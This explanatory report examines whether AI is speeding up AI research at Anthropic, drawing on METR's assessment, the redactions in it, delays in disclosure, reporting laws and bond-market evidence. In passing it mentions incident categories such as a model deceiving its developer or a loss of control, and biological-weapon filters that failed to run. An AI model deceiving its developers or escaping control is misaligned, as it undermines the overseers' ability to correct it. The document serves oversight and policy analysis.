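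Anthropic reported a productivity gain of about four times from a staff survey about its Mythos Preview model, but it isn't obvious what "four times as productive" means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests one straightforward interpretation, that AI is as useful as letting every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including thinking and meetings. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, thought such a large speed-up was very unlikely.

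### What eight times more code implies

Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its shared codebase, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer per day from 2021–2024 to the second quarter of 2026. The company calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

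Suppose a researcher spends ten days on an experiment: five writing code and five choosing the idea, waiting for the computers and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, it takes 0.6 days and the whole experiment takes 5.6. The researcher now works 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time at all, the pace would only double.

This simple version can't fully describe Anthropic, however. If each experiment still needed the same amount of code, the researcher's code output would also have risen only 1.8 times. It rose eightfold, so people are writing more code per experiment or using code to replace other work. Some of this is useful. According to Brinsa, an Anthropic researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because coding a single idea took a day or two. With AI's help, they now test many more ideas.

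Economists have a standard formula for inputs that can partly replace each other. If coding and other work matter equally, a researcher's output is proportional to

√(code × other work).

Eight times as much code then gives √8, or about 2.8 times as much research per person. This is still not the pace of AI progress, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in algorithms and other software is proportional to

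labour^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45.

With the same computing power, 2.8 times as much labour makes algorithmic progress 1.77 times as fast. Algorithms account for only part of overall progress, perhaps 60% to 80% according to *My picture of the present in AI*. If that share is 70% and everything else grows at its old rate, an eightfold rise in code makes the overall pace 0.7 × 1.77 + 0.3, or about 1.5 times the old one.

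The main dispute is over how much of the extra code is useful. AI may write more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for this would reduce the 2.8 in the example to between 1.8 and 2.6. Engineers also write code of little value because code is now easy to write, and some of the code goes into products rather than research. But the example assumes that AI doesn't speed up the researcher's other work, such as planning experiments or analysing the results, so its estimate could also be too low.

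The share of work that AI does has a similar weakness, because the same rise in the share means a much larger speedup when the share is already high. By August, AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision. If that work had previously taken 26% of people's time and now took none, they could do the rest 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. By the same arithmetic, a share of 50% would double their speed and 90% would make them ten times as fast. In reality, supervision takes some time, AI also helps with the other 74%, and the total may include work that nobody would have done without AI.

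### Testing the models

Tests measure what AI can do rather than how people use it. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model can complete with a 50% chance of success. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, then fit a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. A model that completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks has a time horizon of eight hours. The model may take far less than eight hours to complete an eight-hour task, and its time horizon doesn't mean that anyone can rely on it for a day's work.

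METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best models in March 2025.

Whether this is an acceleration depends on which earlier doubling time it is compared with. METR originally found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, which would make the new pace 1.9 times as fast. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for the earlier plot, which would make the new pace only 1.1 times as fast. The set of tasks also changed, so neither ratio reflects only a change in pace.

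The tasks that models do best may also be unrepresentative of research. Developers can train models by trial and error when a computer can check the answers, but checking is much harder for a task such as choosing a research direction. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone who thinks judgement is the bottleneck could therefore accept every time-horizon figure and still expect research to speed up only modestly.

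Tests also become less informative as models improve. When a model already completes nearly every task, a much better one can score only slightly higher. Benzinga (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic became less confident that research was moving less than twice as fast as it would without AI, partly because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements.

A capability index combines many benchmarks, so that harder ones can distinguish strong models after easier ones have stopped doing so. But whether progress appears to be speeding up can depend on the index's scale. Suppose three models, released a year apart, solve 50%, 75% and 95% of the same tasks. In percentage points, the gains are 25 and then 20, so progress has slowed. Measured by the logarithm of the odds of success, which is commonly used to analyse exams, the gains are 1.1 and then 1.8, so progress has sped up by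 a factor of about 1.7.

Pretraining loss measures progress without using tasks. Developers pretrain a model to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. If a model's loss falls from 0.7 to 0.6, the probability it typically gives the correct next piece of text rises from about 50% to 55%. In November, METR analysed losses that OpenAI had published for its base models, tested on the company's own code. The losses had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, while standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

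This is striking evidence of a change at a second company, and the measurement doesn't require anyone to choose tasks or judge answers. But "seven times faster" describes the fall in prediction error, and nobody has a reliable way to convert that into research ability. The models' predictions may also have improved more on OpenAI's code than on other kinds of text. And the error would fall the same way whether people or AI systems had found the improvements.

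### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic combined several of these measures. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 staff interviews. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from two stages of training, the computing power used for each, staff numbers, AI usage and the company's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. The team did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic supplied free use of its AI but did not pay METR. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

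Most of the team concluded that, on clearly defined tasks, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at about double their pace between March 2024 and October 2025. They based this partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted from the published version. The main public evidence is the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI devised to combine results from multiple benchmarks.

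| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| The team's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

At a pace of 1.9, Anthropic made almost two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate in one year. The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty, so it doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true acceleration is in that range. Changing the assumption about difficulty gives results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

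METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make later progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than other companies' models. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have inflated the ratio, even if every score is accurate.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. METR's additional data on unreleased internal models make that explanation much less plausible, and they raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to about 1.9. The two figures share most of their data, so the second only partly confirms the first. The result surprised METR's own team, which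 had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it is less likely that they simply found what they were looking for.

METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers reported "signs of life". According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR nevertheless found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that was holding back progress.

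### Why the cause is harder to establish

METR looked for an acceleration by comparing Anthropic's present pace of research with its recorded past pace. To estimate how much of the acceleration was due to AI, it had to compare the present pace with what the pace would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. METR tentatively judges that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by about 20% without AI. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

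Researchers could in principle measure how much AI speeds up research by having randomly chosen teams work without it. METR did this with individual tasks in 2025, but notes that such studies are becoming more expensive because people now lose so much by working without AI. Companies will be less willing to run these experiments as AI speeds up their research more.

METR confidently ruled out one rival explanation for the acceleration, faster growth in the computing power used for training. Tadepalli raises another, growth in the computing power used for research. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, a company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for the tests. Tadepalli calculates that counting this growth separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

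The disagreement is partly about what "due to AI" means. Suppose labour and computing power for research both triple. By Greenblatt's formula, the pace of software progress also triples. Tripling labour alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast, and tripling computing power alone 1.6 times. If the company would have bought the extra computers anyway, AI raised the pace from 1.6 to 3. If it bought them only because AI had made its researchers faster, AI indirectly caused the whole increase. Even with complete spending records, an auditor would still have to work out what the company would have done without AI.

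The acceleration could also come from a change in training methods. In a comment on METR's assessment, posted on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the pace of OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in 2024. That year, the company introduced reasoning models, which developers train by trial and error to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's pace did not show a similar increase until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

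METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. It disagrees about why progress was still so fast in October 2026, and Anthropic redacted many of the reasons. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. A new training method might produce a faster but steady pace, as it seems to have done at OpenAI, whereas AI's help with research should make the pace keep rising as the models improve. One year of scores isn't enough to tell a steady doubling from the start of a continuing rise.

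Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, finds the AI explanation more worrying than the figure of two suggests. As researchers find the easier improvements sooner, each further one takes more work, so AI has to speed up labour more and more just to keep the pace doubled. She roughly estimates that AI must now make researchers' labour about ten times as fast, close to the staff's own figure of 12. This is weak confirmation, because the staff's figure comes from an emoji poll and hers from a chain of uncertain assumptions. Without this extra difficulty, doubling overall progress in the earlier coding example would take about a fivefold speed-up in labour. The rise in code alone gave only 2.8, so either AI would have to help with much more than coding or other factors would have to contribute.

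Attribution also affects whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in its safety policy. Cotra describes the threshold as requiring both a doubling of the pace of progress and a plausible link to AI's automation of research, and thinks the company has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

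### Could an outsider check the figures?

Accountants who add up the payments leaving a bank should get the same total, but two analysts with the same benchmark scores could reasonably put Anthropic's acceleration at 1.1 or 2.9. Outsiders with full access could check the scores, but they would still have to choose a scale and a reference period.

Anyone with the model and the test text can recalculate pretraining loss, so it can be checked much as a bank's deposits can, but it is much harder to interpret. When depositors withdraw $1 million, the bank needs another $1 million, whereas no one knows how much danger or help a fall of 0.1 in loss corresponds to.

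METR's estimate is therefore more like the spread between banks' lending rates in 2007. It is good evidence that something has changed but poor evidence of the cause, on which the remedy depends. Tadepalli thinks the role of computing power favours rules that limit its use in research. If AI's labour matters more, a government might do better to restrict how companies use their newest models internally. If the acceleration was a one-time gain from a training method, the government might need neither measure.

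People agree more about whether AI is speeding up AI research than about how much. METR's published estimates of the speedup are all above 1x. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". An emergency plan also depends on the size of the speedup. At 1.1 times the old pace, a year's progress takes about 11 months, and at 2.9 times it takes about four.

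## Who sees the evidence of AI research automation, and when

The public has not seen all the evidence about the size and cause of Anthropic's acceleration. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment cover most of the evidence METR found most informative. They include an analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause of today's faster pace, according to Cotra. What is causing the faster pace and what could limit it are two of the most important questions for forecasting whether it will keep rising.

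Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some items were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. Brinsa reports that METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

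People without inside information can be badly wrong. Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula for research progress appears above, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. METR's figure of about two did not surprise Mowshowitz, because people at the companies had been saying publicly that progress was very fast. The redactions made it harder to settle an argument between two well-informed outsiders, although they did not hide the acceleration from everyone.

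### A parliamentary committee asks for the full report

On 27 November, 22 days after METR published its assessment, Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the unredacted version. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he gave the company a week to hand it over or explain each redaction. In September, the committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) had listed possible questions for the four companies, including whether they would accept mandatory reporting of serious safety incidents.

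Anthropic declined on 4 December in a letter from Pip White, its head of UK and Ireland (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White explained the redactions in general terms, saying the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered them serious. She also accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off the company continues to assess.

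Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day. He acknowledged a case for not publishing the material, but argued that this didn't justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a confidential copy by Friday 11 December, and the request was still open on 5 December.

Byrne's distinction is a good one, but a confidential copy carries some risk, since every additional reader might leak it. The copy might also disappoint the committee, because researchers at both METR and Anthropic had seen the evidence and remained very unsure how to put it together. Members of Parliament would need technical advisers to get much further.

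Commons committees can formally demand documents, but the House has few practical ways to punish a company that refuses, especially one based abroad. The committee also could not halt a training run if it objected to what it read. The US Congress has a stronger legal power to obtain documents, and Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

The British government has better access than Parliament, but mostly to evidence of what finished models can do rather than how fast AI research is moving. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models before their release, as the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore confirmed on 3 December in a written answer, UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). To estimate the speed of research, METR needed staff interviews and records from several generations of models. Neither White nor Byrne said whether the institute had seen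 the unredacted assessment.

Even this access depends on goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute cannot legally make companies share their models. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the AI Security Institute until American agencies finished their own reviews, and access resumed after 17 days.

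### The 113 days after 15 July

A second case shows how long evidence can take to come out even when a company reports regularly. It concerns the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in Anthropic's own safety policy, which appears to be the early-warning threshold that METR discusses. In Cotra's paraphrase of the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic reaches it when two conditions hold:

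1. The company observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to AI research.
2. The cause is plausibly AI automating that research, rather than an acceleration in computing power or other inputs.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a risk report that Anthropic published on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate of the speedup was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

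Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Over a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is about 11 days of progress at the old pace, which is tiny compared with the uncertainty. If the estimate were 1.97 with a standard error of 0.3, there would be a 46% chance that the true figure was at least two. Anthropic's public wording was compatible with its best guess, but few readers would have taken "not yet" to mean that the odds were about even.

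The comparison also depends on the baseline for "twice as fast." Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes the public claim as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI. The threshold in Cotra's paraphrase uses a past pace instead. Suppose research now moves at 2.1 times its old pace but would have moved at 1.2 times that pace without AI. The company has then met the first condition, although AI has made its research only 1.75 times as fast.

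On 5 November METR judged it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the early-warning threshold by that date. Anthropic had filed the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld 2026, *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*). Cotra reports that the company, by contrast, told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

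| Date in 2026 | Days after 15 July | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | 0 | End of the period in Anthropic's risk report |
| 12 August | 28 | METR's team starts work at Anthropic |
| 14 August | 30 | Public version puts the speed-up below two; private version calls more than two plausible |
| 29 October | 106 | METR's team finishes its work at the company |
| 5 November | 113 | METR publishes its review |
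| 27 November | 135 | The Commons committee asks for the full acceleration assessment |
| 4 December | 142 | Anthropic declines |

If Anthropic had published its private sentence on 14 August, the public could have learned 83 days earlier that the company might have crossed the threshold, and the delay would have been 30 days. Those 83 days came from a choice about what to publish rather than the difficulty of measuring research. METR's independent judgement would still have taken longer, but readers would have had a reason to watch for it.

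A delay of 113 days is about as long as METR's latest doubling time for time horizons, so by the time the public read about the July models, the best models could probably handle tasks about twice as long. Brinsa argues that when a model helps to build its successor, the delay before disclosure becomes the period in which oversight either happens or doesn't. A 113-day delay puts the public a little over half a generation behind if a new generation takes six months, and almost two generations behind if it takes two months.

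The previous risk report also had a slow review. Anthropic published it in February, and METR (2026) published its review on 8 May. METR accepted the report's conclusion mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model, Claude Opus 4.6, was released, including METR's own tests. Waiting helped in this case because the later evidence was reassuring, but people were using the model throughout. METR also recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, which could give earlier warning.

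Sometimes the company itself is late to notice a problem. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that filters meant to stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons had not run on some contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier. This was a safeguard failure, not evidence of faster research, but an inspector who relied on the company's records might have missed it too.

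Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* praises Anthropic for revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. Its report described an unreleased model that the company has no plans to sell. If Anthropic had been less forthcoming, outsiders would not have had the 15 July date from which to measure the delay.

### What outside assessors may see and publish

The terms on which assessors work have changed quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an earlier review of another part of the August report, was based only on the company's internal version. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication, and readers would never have learned of a vetoed review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes in response to its comments without altering their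 conclusions.

On 15 October Anthropic announced broader terms in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and the company could require narrow redactions but could not veto their reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. For the acceleration assessment, METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information, according to Brinsa. The large loss of evidence from that assessment could be consistent with narrow redactions, since removing one number can make a whole page of analysis uninformative.

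In November, OpenAI described similar arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work inside the company within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay of a few weeks could be very harmful if it held back a warning that research was suddenly speeding up, though it might not matter for a study of how models behave in general.

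Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Their access is similar, but bank examiners report to an agency that can give the bank orders, and the bank can't redact their findings before the agency reads them. METR can warn the public, but it can't make Anthropic slow down.

### What companies have to report by law

Companies already have to report some risks and incidents to governments in California and the European Union, and New York will soon require this too. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act largely follows SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, is a voluntary way to comply with its AI Act.

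| Rule | What a company reports | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule set by the company |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | The same office | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53 | Incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate public authority | 24 hours |
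| RAISE Act | Safety incident | New York State | 72 hours |
| EU code | Risk report on a model | The EU's AI Office | Generally by the time the model goes on the market |
| EU code | Serious incident | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The first row matters most for AI research automation, because it covers models that a company uses only internally. California may therefore have received a summary covering Anthropic's July models well before METR's review. Outsiders could not easily tell, because companies submit these summaries confidentially and the state's public-records law exempts them.

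The short deadlines apply to incidents, and faster research is not in itself an incident. SB 53's definition covers events such as a loss of control that injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Suppose a company's research becomes five times as fast and nothing goes wrong. The company might mention this in its next quarterly summary, up to three months later, if it has assessed the change as a catastrophic risk. None of the three sets of rules specifies a level of acceleration that a company must report.

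Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers and fine them, which gives it much more power than a Commons committee. But the AI Act mainly covers models on the European market, so it generally doesn't cover a model that only a company's own researchers use, even if that model is speeding up the development of the next one.

The recipients also differ in what they can do with a report. California's Office of Emergency Services plans for earthquakes and wildfires, and SB 53 gives it no power to stop a training run. New York is putting its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which closed Signature Bank over a weekend in March 2023. The department has experience acting quickly, but its authority to close a failing bank doesn't extend to AI projects.

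### Secrecy at banks and at AI companies

Confidentiality is normal in bank supervision. American examiners give each bank a secret rating from 1 to 5, which the bank is not allowed to publish, partly because news of a bad rating could start a run and ruin a bank that might have recovered. Japanese officials faced the same problem in 1993, when explaining the danger to the public might have caused the panic they feared.

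AI companies have a comparable argument. If the main danger is that AI research moves too fast, publishing the methods that sped it up could increase the danger. For example, METR's data included how much computing power Anthropic used for each kind of training. A chart of this could help a reader judge what caused the acceleration, but it could also show a rival where to spend its money. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on these grounds, while acknowledging that they made METR's work harder to check.

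Without a right to redact the report, Anthropic might have refused to let METR in. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but was willing to accept them in order to have the report at all. This argument is strong as long as access is voluntary, but it would be weaker if the law gave inspectors a right of entry, as it does at banks.

The same redactions would also suit a company that cared only about staying ahead of its competitors. Byrne wrote that Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies put competition before public safety. Outsiders can't determine the motive from what is missing. They could learn more from whether Anthropic gives the evidence to an official body that sells no AI models and can keep a secret, because that carries much less risk of helping competitors.

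Every quarter the FDIC, a US bank regulator, also publishes the number and total assets of the banks on its list of problem banks, without naming them. Most American banks must also file public accounts within 30 days of the end of each quarter. Anthropic was about as prompt with its risk report, which appeared 30 days after the period it covered. But banks must use standard definitions and can be punished for false figures, whereas Anthropic chose both its measure of acceleration and how to describe it.

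A published total would reveal more about individual AI developers than it does about individual banks, because there are only a few leading developers and thousands of banks. If a government published the average acceleration across three companies, each could use its own figure to work out the combined figure for the other two. The government might therefore have to choose between publishing very little and keeping the figures to itself.

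Officials might not use the evidence even if they had it. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had the evidence and the power to give the bank orders, but still acted too slowly. When the run came, though, they already knew the bank, so Fed staff could spend the night looking for collateral instead of learning how the bank worked. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR needed 11 weeks to reach an uncertain judgement about the company. An agency that began asking questions only once it suspected an emergency could easily need as long.

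## What financial markets say about AI progress

Anthropic can withhold METR's evidence from a parliamentary committee, but investors can still guess what it contains. Anyone who correctly predicts before others do that AI will transform the economy can make money by trading on that prediction, and the trades move public prices. Premise 3 would be wrong if some price moved reliably as an intelligence explosion approached. The best candidate is the interest rate on long-term government bonds, which in theory is more clearly connected to AI than any company's share price is.

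### Why growth and extinction should both raise interest rates

Someone who expects to be ten times richer in 2040 has little reason to save for 2040, and someone who expects to be dead by then has even less. If many people think either way, they save less and borrow more, and borrowers have to offer higher interest. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, therefore propose watching long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after subtracting expected inflation. A standard formula for the real rate is

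*r* = *ρ* + *γg* − ½*γ*²*v* + *δ*.

Here *ρ* is impatience, the extra interest people want just for waiting a year, and *g* is the expected yearly growth of consumption. Risk aversion, *γ*, also measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If *γ* is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of another dollar to them, and if *γ* is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. The third term is precautionary saving, which grows with *v*, the variance of growth, because people save more when the future might turn out badly. The yearly risk of extinction is *δ*. Chow and colleagues count it as part of impatience, since both make people care less about future income.

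Suppose impatience is 1%, *γ* is 1, and people expect growth of 2% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The precautionary term is only 0.02 points, and the real rate is about 3%. Growth of 30% a year, Chow and colleagues' benchmark for transformative AI, would raise the rate to about 31%. If growth stayed at 2% but people saw a 5% risk of extinction every year, the rate would be about 8%.

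Uncertainty can reverse the effect. With *γ* at 2, the same ordinary economy has a real rate of 4.9%. Suppose news about AI doubles expected growth to 4% but raises the standard deviation to 20 points. The growth term and the precautionary term are then both 8 points and cancel out, so the rate falls to 1%.

Chow and colleagues also tested the link between growth and interest rates, using inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts from 89 countries. Real rates tended to be higher where forecasters expected faster growth, and to rise when forecasters became more optimistic. However, none of the forecasts came close to 30% growth, and the link might not hold if growth came mainly from new products. For example, a person who expects to be able to buy an extra fifty years of healthy life in 2045 has a good reason to save for it. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest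 rates?* (2025) similarly objects that economic growth is "not really one thing".

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first argued that because real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong. Halperin noted in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that the 30-year real rate had reached 2.75% by 31 March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He still thought it was far too low for investors to be confidently expecting explosive growth soon.

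### A 10% chance is almost invisible

Long-term rates are much stronger evidence against a confident expectation of explosive growth than against a modest chance of it. Suppose investors think there is a 10% chance that growth will jump to 30% twenty years from now, and a 90% chance that it will stay at 2%. With *γ* at 1, a bond that pays one dollar in thirty years is worth about 41 cents today if growth stays at 2%. If growth jumps, the bond is worth about 2.5 cents, because its owner will by then be so rich that an extra dollar matters little. The weighted average is about 37 cents, which implies an interest rate of 3.3%, compared with 3% if investors were certain that growth would stay at 2%.

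A 10% chance of extinction within the thirty years would have almost the same effect, because extinction would make the bond worthless. Even a 50% chance of explosive growth would raise the rate only to 5.1%.

By the earlier formula for acting under uncertainty, a 10% chance of an emergency justifies a response if failing to act is nine times as bad as a false alarm. To detect that chance in long-term interest rates, an official would have to pick out a change of a third of a percentage point among much larger ones. Halperin estimates that long-term rates have risen by about 3.5 points since the worst of the pandemic, probably because central banks were fighting inflation. He adds that borrowing to build data centres is probably raising rates too. That effect comes from companies' current spending and could occur even if nobody expected an intelligence explosion.

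### Bond yields around thirty model releases

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying how rates change when AI news arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; revised July 2026) covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The 2025 version covered only releases from 2023 and 2024. The study measures yields on ordinary US government bonds and on inflation-linked bonds for up to 30 trading days before and after each release. Many of these periods overlapped, so Andrews and Farboodi estimated the average change for each day relative to a release and let one trading day count towards several releases.

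Yields fell around the model releases, by more than 10 basis points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Under the simple theory, they should have risen if the releases had made investors expect faster growth or extinction. The fall typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Andrews and Farboodi point out that some outside experts had early access to the models.

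Other news also moves bond yields, so they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with release dates drawn at random within each year. With a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, a result as extreme as the real one would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after adjusting for the many bonds they tested. With the longer window, the figure was 13%, which is weak evidence.

The results are stronger when the releases are split into good and bad news about AI progress. On the forecasting website Metaculus, people predict when developers will first announce a general AI system. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier. A result that extreme would occur by chance less than 1% of the time over the shorter window and 4% of the time over the longer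 one.

One of the release dates, 14 March 2023, came four days after regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, when investors had a reason to buy government bonds that was unrelated to AI. Removing that date, or any other single date, changes the results little, but removing certain sets of two or three dates can make them statistically insignificant.

The choice of models affects the results more. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) covers 47 releases, 24 of closed models and 23 of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about 10 basis points around closed releases and rose by about 10 around open ones, so the average over all releases was close to zero. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the Metaculus forecast forward and those that pushed it back. If yields responded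 only to the pace of AI progress, open and closed models of similar quality should have moved them in the same direction. Investors may care more about who will profit from AI, or the two kinds of release may have coincided with different economic news.

Even if the effect is real, one release is very weak evidence for it. Suppose yields typically move by 6 basis points a day for reasons unrelated to AI. Over 30 trading days, these random movements have a standard deviation of about 33 basis points, three times the average fall. Using the earlier method for adding up evidence, an observer would need about 52 releases to go from 1% to 10% confidence that the effect is real. There were 16 release dates in 2025, so at that rate this would take more than three years.

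### Competing explanations for the fall in yields

A change in any term of the interest-rate formula could explain the fall. Investors may have lowered their expectations of growth. With *γ* at 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have had to reduce expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or 1.5 points over all 30 releases. The total is large, since the American economy grows by only two or three percent a year.

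Investors may instead have become less worried about extinction, or less hopeful of a world so rich that money no longer matters. The yearly probability of such an extreme outcome would have to fall by about 0.1 percentage points per release, or almost 3 percentage points in total. This shift can't be the whole explanation. Ordinary and inflation-linked bonds would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in the risk of extinction should leave the ratio of their prices the same, but Andrews and Farboodi found that the ratio changed for longer-term bonds.

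Greater uncertainty would also lower yields, but in their model it should lower interest rates more at longer horizons, and they found almost no sign of that pattern.

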